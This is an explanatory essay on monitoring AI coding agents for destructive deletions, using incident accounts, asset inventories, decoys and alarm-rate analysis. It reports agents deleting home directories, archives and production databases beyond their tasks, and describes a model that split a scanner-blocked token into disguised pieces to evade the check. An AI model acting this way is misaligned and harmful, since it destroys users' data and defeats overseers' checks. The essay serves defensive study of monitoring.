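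Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that the user lost years of project files and family photos and couldn't recover them. Solid-state drives like the Mac's often erase data soon after it is deleted, following a command called TRIM. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, also cites an earlier report, from October 2025, that Claude Code made a similar deletion on a Windows machine running Linux.

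A more complicated case comes from the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. Udaya Kumar P L, honorary director of its project to record ancient inscriptions, reported that Claude Code deleted part of its archive on 19 July 2026. The details below are from his report in GitHub issue 82165, as relayed by The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*.

The task was to clear a web application's cache. Claude used `find`, a program that searches for files, to look for folders with "ache" in their names. For each one, `find` was supposed to run the following:

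`-exec sudo -u www-data sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;`

`sh -c` starts a second shell and gives it a short script. In the script, `$1` stands for the first value passed to that shell, which should have been the folder that `find` had found. But Claude had put the script in double quotes, and a shell still fills in variables inside double quotes. The expansion went like this:

1. The outer shell read the whole line before `find` started. It had no first value of its own, so it replaced `$1` with nothing.
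2. `find` received the altered script, `rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`.
3. When `find` came to a matching folder, it put the folder's path in place of `{}` and passed it to the inner shell. The script no longer contained `$1`, so the path had no effect.
4. The inner shell joined the empty string to `/*`, a pattern that matches everything at the top of the file system. It replaced the pattern with a list such as `/bin /etc /home /mnt` and started `rm` with that list.

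Single quotes around the script would have prevented this, because the outer shell would not have expanded `$1`. The `2>/dev/null` at the end discards error messages, so the agent would not have seen any errors from `rm` about files it couldn't delete.

The machine ran Linux inside Windows using WSL2, which makes the Windows drives available under `/mnt`, so the deletion spread to the C: and D: drives. According to the blog, it went on for about four minutes. The agent noticed and tried to stop the process, but the safety classifier blocked two attempts, and Udaya shut WSL2 down himself. The society lost roughly 15% of its records, including the only photographs of particular sites.

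The CyberSec Guru's account of the permissions is doubtful. The blog says the command ran with elevated privileges, through `sudo -u www-data`, and gained more as `rm` moved through the folders. But `sudo -u www-data` switches to an account for web servers that normally has few rights, and deleting files doesn't give a program more rights. WSL2 usually lets Linux programs change whatever the Windows user could change on the Windows drives, so the losses there are plausible. Wiping out the Linux system and its databases, which the blog also reports, would need some other explanation, such as unusually loose file permissions.

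The machine had Claude Code 2.1.204. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.1.205 changed auto mode to ask before running `rm -rf` on a variable that it can't resolve from context. That version was already public on 17 July, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of it as the latest release on that date. The update may not have helped, though, because a classifier could miss the quoting mistake, as a person might, and think that `$1` obviously referred to the cache folder.

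Even a command with no variables can have an unexpected target. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a Codex agent tried to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` and almost everything in the surrounding workspace disappeared. The command went through PowerShell, then Windows' older command shell, then `rmdir`. The user suspects that the folder's name was dropped between these steps, but did not confirm this. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, although deleting a small folder should be almost instant. A monitor could use a long running time as a simple sign that a deletion is larger than it looks.

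### Matching text, parsing, dry runs and counting effects

An operator can estimate the size of a deletion by searching the command for known patterns, parsing its structure, doing a dry run or counting what changes. These methods would give the following results for the two `rm` commands above.

| Method | Home directory | Mythic Society |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text in the request | An alarm, if a rule covers `~/` | `rm -rf` with a variable, but no sign of the root folder |
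| Parsing the request | The home directory as a target | The root folder, but only if the parser handles both shells |
| Dry run | A list of the targets and their contents | A list that begins with `/bin` |
| Counting effects | A rapidly growing number of deleted files | A rapidly growing number of deleted files |

Matching text is quick and easy to explain, but the rules are often too narrow. Splunk's *Linux Data Destruction Command* rule looks for `rm` with the option `--no-preserve-root`. The common Linux version of `rm` will not delete the root folder `/` without that option. Neither of the commands above contained or needed it. The Mac command named the home directory, and at the Mythic Society the shell had replaced `/*` with the names of the folders inside the root, so `rm` never received `/` itself. Splunk has identified no false positives for its rule, but false positives are easier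 to avoid when a rule matches so few commands.

Another problem is that the same command can be written in different ways. Claude Code did not apply the same path checks to `/bin/cp` as to `cp`, which is the same program, until Anthropic changed it in November 2026. *SkillsMetric* (2026), which tests automatic checks on add-on instructions and code for agents, gives the example of a Python call that deletes a user's `Projects` folder. It points out that the call has the same syntax as an ordinary cleanup, so a checker would need to know what is in the folder and why the agent is deleting it.

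The choice of which record to monitor matters a great deal. The harness logs the command as the model wrote it, with `~/` or `$1` unexpanded. The operating system's record of a program start has the arguments after the shell has expanded them. For the Mac command, that record would contain the full path of the home directory, and at the Mythic Society it would contain `/bin`, `/etc` and the rest. A simple text rule for `rm` with such folders among its targets would work on these entries. However, the program has already started by then, and a Python script that deletes files would not start `rm` at all.

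A parser breaks a command into its parts and can undo some attempts to disguise it. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that rewrites each shell command into a standard form before evaluating it. In one example, a command hides `rm -rf` by storing the pieces in separate variables, and the checker reassembles them. If a command can't be parsed and contains a high-risk word, the checker denies it, which is the right default for deletions.

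A parser can also flag a risk without knowing a variable's value. ShellCheck, a tool that checks shell scripts, has a warning, *SC2115*, for commands such as `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. The recommended form, `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`, makes the command fail if the variable is empty. If Claude had taken the same precaution in the Mythic Society case by writing `${1:?}`, the outer shell would have stopped with an error before `find` ran, even with the wrong quotation marks.

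In a dry run, the harness lists what a command would delete without deleting it. Replacing `rm -rf` with `echo` in the Mythic Society command would have printed the folders at the top of the file system. The edited command has to keep the original quotation marks, or it is no longer testing the same command. To count the files, the harness has to look inside each folder. It must treat links as the real command would, because a listing that doesn't follow a link can miss all the files it leads to. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a cleanup that followed links on Windows and deleted about 48,000 live files.

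Many actions, such as running a script that sends an email and then deletes files, have no proper dry run. Amazon's API for virtual servers has a `DryRun` option, but it only checks whether the caller has permission. Even when a proper dry run is possible, the files can change before the real run.

For some commands, a narrower check of the target is enough. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code now gives its classifier the repository's git status, which shows whether uncommitted changes could be lost. Anthropic also describes a much larger operation that the classifier flagged in time. An agent had tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

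Counting effects is the most reliable way to measure the size of a change, since the count doesn't depend on how the command is written. But it needs records of effects from the system where the deletion happens, and the first objects are gone before the count begins. An operator can combine it with a check of the request, in which the harness resolves the targets and counts their contents before a deletion starts. The harness holds any command whose size it can't determine and pauses the agent if the effects exceed the estimate. At the Mythic Society, a count of deleted files could have raised an alarm in the first few seconds of the four-minute incident.

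### Changed rows and rewritten files

Bulk modifications are easier to count in a database than in a file system. PostgreSQL returns a row count after an `UPDATE` or `DELETE`, as in `UPDATE 48210`, so the harness can get the count from the tool's result. This count can overstate the change because it includes rows that matched the condition but already had the new value. It also omits rows in other tables that the database changes automatically as a result, so it can understate the change. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, returns no count.

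Databases also allow an unusually good dry run. Suppose a museum's agent needs to correct one member's address. The program that runs the agent's SQL can open a transaction, run the `UPDATE` and compare the number of changed rows with a limit. It commits the change if PostgreSQL returns 1, but rolls it back if PostgreSQL returns 48,210 because the agent left out the `WHERE` clause. The changed rows stay locked until the transaction ends, so the check has to be automatic and quick. Some statements can't be checked this way, such as `DROP DATABASE`, which PostgreSQL can't run inside a transaction.

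An agent can also make 5,000 separate updates of one row each. The counts add up to 5,000 whether the agent changed 5,000 different rows or the same row 5,000 times. To tell which, the monitor needs a log that identifies the row changed in each update.

A monitor needs to measure how much of each file was lost as well as how many files changed. A formatting tool that adjusts the spacing in 3,000 source files produces the same count as an agent that replaces the code in 3,000 files with placeholders. Some programs save files without altering them, so the monitor should compare hashes from before and after to find the files that changed. For files tracked by git, `git diff --numstat` lists the lines added and removed in each one. If most of the changed files keep nearly all their lines, the cause is probably a formatter, but if most shrink by 90%, someone should investigate immediately.

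File size doesn't reveal an overwrite when the new contents are as long as the old. MITRE's `EntropyChangeRate` field, listed for macOS, is meant to detect files overwritten with random-looking data, such as encrypted data. It works better for text than for photos, because compressed images already look fairly random. It also wouldn't reveal that an agent had replaced a price list with invented prices, since the new file would be about as large and as random as the old one. To detect that, the operator would have to compare the prices with an earlier copy.

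## Recognising the loss of a critical asset

Counts and rates of deletions can't detect the loss of one valuable object, because a developer who clears out downloaded packages removes far more files and loses nothing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, which he later recovered from Dropbox.

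A tool call that deletes a table doesn't show whether the table is critical or temporary. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developer had just created them and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost no production data. But the controls could not distinguish a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. Salomon and colleagues work for a security company and have not released the underlying records, though their point doesn't depend on how often this happens.

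Some destructive calls don't look like deletions. Older versions of Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, plan changes using a disposable second database called a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 ran `prisma migrate diff` in July 2026 and gave the live database's address as the shadow. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, although the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. To recognise the danger, a monitor would have needed to know which database was at that address.

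### The asset inventory

A monitor can get this knowledge from an inventory, a list of the operator's assets that it consults whenever a call has a target. In the earlier example, a museum's agent dropped a table called `donations_import`. The museum's inventory might have these entries for that table and for its list of members:

| Field | Members | Failed import |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `db-main-2 / members / public.members` | `db-main-2 / members / public.donations_import` |
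| Environment | Production | Production |
| Owner | Membership office | The developer who ran the import |
| What depends on it | Renewals, door passes, online shop | Nothing |
| Independent backup | Nightly, in a separate storage account | The same |
| Last restore test | 14 September 2026 | The same |

Both tables are in production and have the same backup, but they differ in who owns them and what depends on them. An inventory with only environment labels would not show these differences.

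A backup is independent if it survives the deletion of the original and the agent's credentials can't delete it. The inventory also needs the date of the last restore test, because a backup can stop working without anyone noticing. In October 2026, the producers of a Swedish television competition lost the finished edit of a whole season. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from the raw footage.

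Much of an inventory can come from existing records. Cloud customers can tag their resources, for example with `environment=production`. Infrastructure definitions, the files a program uses to create servers and databases, show which resources exist and how they refer to one another. Connection logs show which applications have used a database recently, though they can miss a job that runs once a year. People usually have to supply the owner's name and judge how serious a loss would be.

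Most government advice on inventories of industrial equipment also applies here. CISA's *Asset Inventory Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2025), written by American security agencies and partners in five other countries, recommends classifying assets by function or criticality and mapping their dependencies. It also tells companies to keep inventories current through change management, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In practice, whoever changes a system should update its inventory entry as part of the same job.

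Tags can still be wrong. When somebody copies a production server for testing, the copy may keep its production tag and cause needless alarms. It is worse if a prototype tagged `test` acquires paying customers and nobody changes the tag, because the monitor will ignore its deletion.

Staging and production can also share a resource. The cleanup that reached about 48,000 live Windows files through links was part of rebuilding a test copy, which any sensible inventory would have labelled as a test environment. TechRadar reports that the copy contained 614 of these links. The deletion also destroyed git's stored copies, so version control couldn't restore the files. A monitor has to resolve such links before it consults the inventory, then apply the strictest label on anything the target leads to.

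Settings files can redirect a command in the same way. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up production credentials from a `.env` file without looking for them. Without that file, the same command would have run harmlessly on a local database.

A database created at noon will also be missing from the asset list until the next nightly scan, so the monitor shouldn't treat an unlisted target as unimportant. It can refer the target to a person to classify, unless the logs show that the agent created it earlier in the same session.

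### Alarms at a count of one

Deleting even one asset of certain kinds should raise an alarm. Production databases are the obvious example. Deleting backups and snapshots (copies of a disk or database at one moment) causes no outage, so nobody may notice until they need one. Losing an encryption key can make every dataset that depends on it unreadable, and losing audit logs removes evidence about the other losses. Engineers may also have to reconstruct networks and permissions by hand if they lose the definitions from which a company rebuilds its infrastructure, even if the data survives.

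The alarm should also cover calls that remove a safeguard from one of these assets. For example, a database in Amazon's database service can't be deleted while deletion protection is on, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. An agent would have to turn the protection off first, so an alarm on that call would come before any data was lost.

It isn't always clear whether an object belongs to one of these classes. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that maintain servers. Reviewers found agents taking destructive shortcuts, including deleting live replica data from Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Losing one of three copies may be harmless if the other two are healthy, but not if they are out of date. So the inventory would need to show the state of the other copies.

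### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online data community, involved three of these classes. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud.

He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match written definitions. Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the new site to the setup that already ran the community's course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.

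Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that it planned about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the creation had started before he could react. He stopped it and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. He also says he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.

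While Claude worked, Grigorev copied an archive of his old Terraform folder to the new computer and told Claude about it. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run.

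The command removed the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the machine he used to reach the network. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

None of these targets appeared in the command. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform destroy` removes every object managed by the configuration in the current working directory. When Claude replaced the state file, the command's target changed from the duplicates to production.

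A harness could have obtained the list with a dry run, `terraform plan -destroy`, then looked up each resource in the inventory and stopped when it reached the database. Terraform also has a `-target` option for destroying one named resource and its dependencies.

An alarm could have gone off even earlier, when the agent unpacked the archive and overwrote Terraform's state file. Terraform rewrites this file during normal work, so an alarm on every change would be useless, but the operator could set one for whenever any other program writes to it.

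Grigorev expected a short outage, since Amazon's service backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. The event list showed the latest backup, but he couldn't open it. AWS support told him that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. According to AWS's documentation, a customer who deletes a database can choose whether to keep its automated backups, while manual snapshots survive either way. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* notes that Terraform deletes automated backups by default. Grigorev doesn't give his own setting, but this default would explain the loss.

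AWS still had a snapshot that he couldn't see. He paid for business support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS restored the snapshot roughly 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. According to AWS's documentation, recovery with support's help might be possible for up to six days, so a customer who noticed the loss after a week could have been too late.

Effect records would have shown the database deletion, but an alert based on MITRE's list of calls for Amazon's cloud could still have missed it. The list includes `DeleteDBCluster` but not `DeleteDBInstance`, which deletes a single database instance. MITRE's description does also mention `Delete*`, a pattern that would match it. `DeleteDBInstance` can also delete automated backups, so an operator can't count on a separate `DeleteSnapshot` entry to show their loss.

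This account depends almost entirely on Grigorev, who blames himself rather than the agent. Press reports are less precise about the state file. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware) says that Grigorev uploaded it, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only a setup mistake on a new laptop. Neither mentions that the agent replaced the file, which made the destroy command target production.

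Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. The result of that job belongs in an inventory's "last restore test" field.

### A simple priority rule

Once the monitor has an inventory, it still has to decide which calls need a person's attention first. It can rank them by how critical the target is, how hard it would be to restore, and whether it is in the environment the task was about. The monitor should take the task's environment from the user's instructions or the harness's settings, not from the agent.

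*MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing risks in agent systems, grades the impact on each asset as low, moderate or high, taking into account how easy recovery is. The scores below, for four invented tool calls, instead rate criticality as if no backup existed, so that recovery isn't counted twice. Each score runs from 1 (least worrying) to 3 (most worrying), with 2 for an unknown environment.

| Call | Task | Target | Criticality | Recovery | Mismatch | Product |
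|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rebuild staging | Staging database that a script can recreate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Fix a bug in staging | Scratch table in production, with no copy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | Cut storage costs in production | Only backup of the customer database | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| D | Fix a bug in staging | Production customer database, with a tested backup that takes an hour to restore | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

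Multiplying the scores puts A at the bottom and D at the top, which is reasonable. But B and C both score 9, so any threshold that alerts an engineer to the loss of the only backup will also alert them about the scratch table. C scores no higher because the task and the target are both in production, but that is little reassurance, since an agent trying to cut storage costs is quite likely to delete backups.

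The scores are also only ranks. A criticality of 3 is worse than 1, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad. If the company had rated its most critical assets 10 instead of 3, C would score 30 and B would still score 9, even though the calls were the same.

A fixed rule avoids this by checking conditions in order:

1. If the target is in one of the always-alarm classes and no authorised person has approved this particular loss, page an engineer.
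2. Otherwise, if the inventory doesn't list the target or its environment doesn't match the task's, ask someone to check within the hour.
3. Otherwise, if nobody can restore the target in acceptable time, add the call to a daily review.
4. Otherwise, just log it.

C and D now go to an engineer immediately, B is checked within the hour, and A is only logged. At DataTalks.Club, comparing environments might not have helped, because development and production shared one Terraform state. The first condition would still have flagged the database. If several calls meet the same condition, an engineer can use the product to help decide which to look at first.

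The first condition also catches planned work, such as a nightly job that removes expired snapshots. The operator can approve that job in advance, but only for snapshots above a certain age and only while a newer, tested copy exists.

### Decoy objects

An operator can also plant decoys, which have no real use and which no legitimate task should touch, such as a database table that no application reads or a fake password in a settings file. If an agent deletes the table or tries the password, the monitor raises an alarm. Decoys are much older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea and identifying four kinds: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and made-up credentials.

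Much of the research on decoy files concerns ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. *DEFEAT* (2026) describes decoys as simple and effective, but says sophisticated ransomware can recognise or ignore them. An agent tidying a folder has no reason to avoid a decoy, but it may reach it too late. *CanCal* (2024) warns of the same problem with ransomware, which may encrypt real files first. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Machine Learning Based File Trap Selection Methods* (2024) identifies random order as one cause of this delay.

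The size of the delay is easy to estimate. If a program deletes *n* real files and *d* decoys in random order, the average number of real files it deletes before the first decoy is

`n / (d + 1)`

If an agent deletes files in random order from a folder with 1,000 real files and one decoy, it deletes an average of 500 real files before it reaches the decoy. Nine decoys reduce that average to 100 but clutter the folder. One `rm -rf` command can delete all 1,000 files within seconds, so the operator may get the alarm only after the files are gone.

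Cleanup tasks also cause false alarms. An agent asked to delete an abandoned project folder will rightly delete any decoy inside it. An agent searching a database for unused tables will find the decoy table near the top of its list, because no application reads it, which is also what makes it a good decoy. Other programs sometimes open decoys by accident, and *ranDecepter* (2025) notes that this triggers false alerts. Raising alarms only for deletions and changes would remove many of these false alarms, but not the ones from cleanups.

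A decoy doesn't help when an agent goes straight to a real target. In a small experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), agents tried to export protected records from a mock online service. In two sessions with decoys, an agent found a real key that the service had leaked and exported the records without requesting a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one and ran 20 sessions with another model. The agent used the fake key in 19 of them, and the service cut off its access. None of the 20 sessions ended in an export, but removing the leak without adding a decoy gave the same result, so the decoy's measurable benefit was detection.

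In a separate test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the fake one, tried it and lost access. The use of a decoy therefore doesn't always indicate an attacker. The models were small, so larger agents may behave differently, and the tests didn't involve deletions.

Fake credentials may still be more useful than fake files for preventing the loss of a single asset. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token before it could delete anything. If it had found and tried a fake one first, an alarm could have gone off before it deleted the volume. The response to such an alarm should be easy to reverse, since the agent may be doing legitimate work. Ghifiardi's system blocked the client for 15 minutes, which would give someone time to read the logs.

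## False alarms, missed deletions and the time left to act

A person or program has to respond to every alarm, whether it comes from a file count, an inventory rule or a decoy. Destructive calls are so rare among an agent's harmless ones that even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. The few real alarms may come after the data has been deleted.

### Why most alarms are false

The cause is the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its effect on programs that look for intruders in computer systems. The same formula applies to deletions:

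`share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 - b) × f)`

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate (the share of destructive calls that raise an alarm) and *f* is the false positive rate.

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 delete calls a day, of which two are destructive. A monitor that detects 90% of destructive calls and has a false positive rate of 0.5% would raise about 500 false alarms a day and, on average, 1.8 real ones, so about 0.4% of its alarms would be real. An engineer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need almost 17 hours to review one day's alarms.

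Catching more destructive calls would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught both destructive calls every day would still raise about 500 false alarms a day, and the share would still round to 0.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 55,000 harmless calls. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in testing, which is more than 200 times that rate.

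Axelsson assumes the same base rate, with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. If the detector never misses an intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per thousand harmless events, only 2% are real, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He found no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff will tolerate. Based on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, he thought most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

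An inventory check can reduce the number of calls that reach the monitor. Suppose it filters out deletions of temporary files and other unimportant objects, leaving 2,000 calls, including both destructive ones.

| | All delete calls | After the inventory check |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the monitor examines | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Destructive calls among them | 2 | 2 |
| Real alarms a day, on average | 1.8 | 1.8 |
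| False alarms a day | 500 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% | 15% |

Engineers can manage twelve alarms a day, but this result depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the inventory never discards a destructive call. If it wrongly listed one in five of the affected objects as unimportant, the overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 72%. The engineers would probably not notice, because the alarms they did get would look much the same as before.

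The other assumption is that the false positive rate stays at 0.5%. It could rise, because the remaining calls all affect something important, so the harmless ones look more like the destructive ones. At a rate of 5%, the monitor would raise 100 false alarms a day, and less than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Grouping alarms by session also helps, since an agent that clears an old folder with 40 commands can raise 40 false alarms for one piece of work.

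Another proposal is to wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense when an intruder keeps leaving traces, but an agent can delete a database with one call and never do anything suspicious again.

### What deployed monitors report

Few figures from working monitors have been published, and none of those below measures the error rate for destructive deletions in ordinary use. The figures also depend on who judged whether each alarm was correct.

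The largest deployment with published results is at Uber. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that covers more than 7,200 of the company's computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens the sessions, and a second investigates anything suspicious. Security analysts labelled the resulting alerts as follows:

| Analysts' label | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
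| Real | 34% |
| Correctly flagged but not malicious, mostly Uber's own security testing | 17% |
| False | 49% |

Half of the alerts were false, a far smaller share than in the invented example above, but most of the real ones concerned exposed passwords and keys, which are relatively common at Uber. If a monitor looked only for destructive deletions and had the same false positive rate, a smaller share of its alerts would be real. The analysts labelled only alerts, so their labels can't show how much the system missed. Li and colleagues also don't say how many alerts there were.

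The same system raised no false alarms in a benchmark with 260 harmless tasks, where it detected 28 of 42 attacks. The labels came with the tasks, which the researchers had adapted from other benchmarks, generated with a language model or built from known attack techniques. In production, the false alerts came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases. Even zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would produce more than 100 false alarms.

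OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the company's internal coding agents. A second agent, the reviewer, approves or denies any action that would leave the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the coding agent can reach. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

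The team measured unnecessary denials using requests that users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% were all false positives only if the users were right every time. If a user approved a dangerous command out of habit, denying it was correct.

OpenAI tested detection on artificial cases labeled by the people or programs that wrote them. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task, a set that includes irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of attacks in which hidden instructions tried to run code or send data outside, but only 90.2% when the set also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the misses were cases that the reviewer did not consider serious enough to deny, and researchers often agreed with it. Some of the drop may therefore be due to incorrect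 labels, a common problem with deletions because the same command can be harmless or disastrous.

OpenAI also has a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose request was blocked because a scanner had recognised a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. An agent could similarly turn off a database's deletion protection in one call and delete the database an hour later.

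The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of them, a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did the first time.

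OpenAI uses a separate AI agent to review alerts from the security software on its employees' computers before the security team does. This agent compares each alert with the coding agent's logs and sends its analysis to the team, according to OpenAI (2026). The company does not report how many alerts the agent reviews.

Data from Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, gives a rough idea of auto mode's alarm volume. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but nobody has published labels showing which blocks were correct. If each session had 26 checked calls, a false positive rate of 0.4% per call would alone produce at least one wrongful block in 10% of sessions.

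Some monitors raise almost no alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks a working agent once a day for silent failures, which people can easily overlook. It raised no alarms in 12 days, so the share of its alarms that were real is undefined, as the paper states. Nobody found a failure that it had missed either, so the trial shows that the program caused no disruption, but not that it can detect failures in live use.

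An operator can also reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates a monitor that replays coding agents' actions and looks for repetitive behaviour, with recorded task failures as labels. At a strict setting, it had no false alarms but caught 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were real. That 86.4% would not carry over to destructive deletions, which are much rarer than task failures. If half the runs had failed, for instance, the looser setting's figures would imply a false positive rate of about 13%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless calls would produce about 13,000 false alarms.

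### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

Even a correct alarm may come too late. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, during a cleanup that followed links out of a test copy. The claim rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared from the site.

The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses past stock option prices, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh rebuilt the test copy, and its cleanup deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300, according to a second TechRadar article. Neither git nor a remote backup could restore the files that should have been kept.

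The live files disappeared at an average of about 468 a second. If the rate was steady, the loss depends on three delays:

`files lost = 468 × (time to log + time to decide + time to stop)`

With a total delay of five seconds, the developer would have lost about 2,340 files, or 5% of the total. That would be a great improvement, although the lost files might have included the most important ones.

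The monitors above take much longer than five seconds. Li and colleagues report that their system took an average of 18.5 seconds to analyse a benchmark task, and at Uber it also has to wait for logs, which are collected once an hour. *Bian Que* (2026), which describes an AI system for handling ordinary operations alerts on an online platform, reports a diagnosis within five minutes in 95% of cases. Four out of five diagnoses were correct, and an engineer would still have to act on them.

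| Delay before the deletion stops | Live files lost |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2,340 |
| 18.5 seconds, the average analysis in Li and colleagues' benchmark | 8,660 |
| 5 minutes, the usual limit for a diagnosis in *Bian Que* | All 48,218 |
| 1 hour, the longest wait for logs at Uber | All 48,218 |
| 24 hours, the longest wait for a daily check | All 48,218 |

To stop a deletion like this one, the monitor has to apply a simple rule to effect records as they arrive and respond automatically. At this speed, the deletion would reach a limit of 100 files in about a fifth of a second. But the job was also supposed to delete 7,300 files, so that rule could have interrupted legitimate work. A rule against deleting anything outside the test copy would be more precise, as long as the monitor resolved the links before checking each file's location.

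The response should not depend on the agent. At the Mythic Society, for example, a safety classifier blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the deletion. The harness, or a separate program with the necessary permission, should end the process deleting files and any processes it has started. For a series of remote deletions, it should revoke the credential instead, though requests the service has already accepted may still finish.

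None of this helps with a single fast call, such as the request that deleted the whole volume at PocketOS. That deletion was finished before any log of its effect existed. In such cases, an alarm can only prompt someone to start the recovery. That person can save the logs, suspend jobs that might overwrite or expire the remaining copies, and contact the provider. If the files were on a laptop, that person should also stop using it, since new data can overwrite the deleted files.

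Starting such a recovery a few seconds earlier makes little difference, but starting a few days earlier can determine whether it succeeds. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* found that people took between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures of the agent it studied. At DataTalks.Club, AWS still had a hidden snapshot after the deletion, but such copies may last only six days.

### Would it be better to block the call?

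Monitoring logs may seem pointless if an alarm can't undo a nine-second deletion. A check that runs before the call can prevent the loss, because the harness can deny the call or refer it to a person. An operator who trusts that decision needs no alarm afterwards.

Uber's experience supports this. The company had more alerts about exposed credentials than people could review, and the credentials had often left the company before the alerts appeared. Li and colleagues therefore added a program that scans each prompt for secrets and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 different credentials the program flagged, 206 were real.

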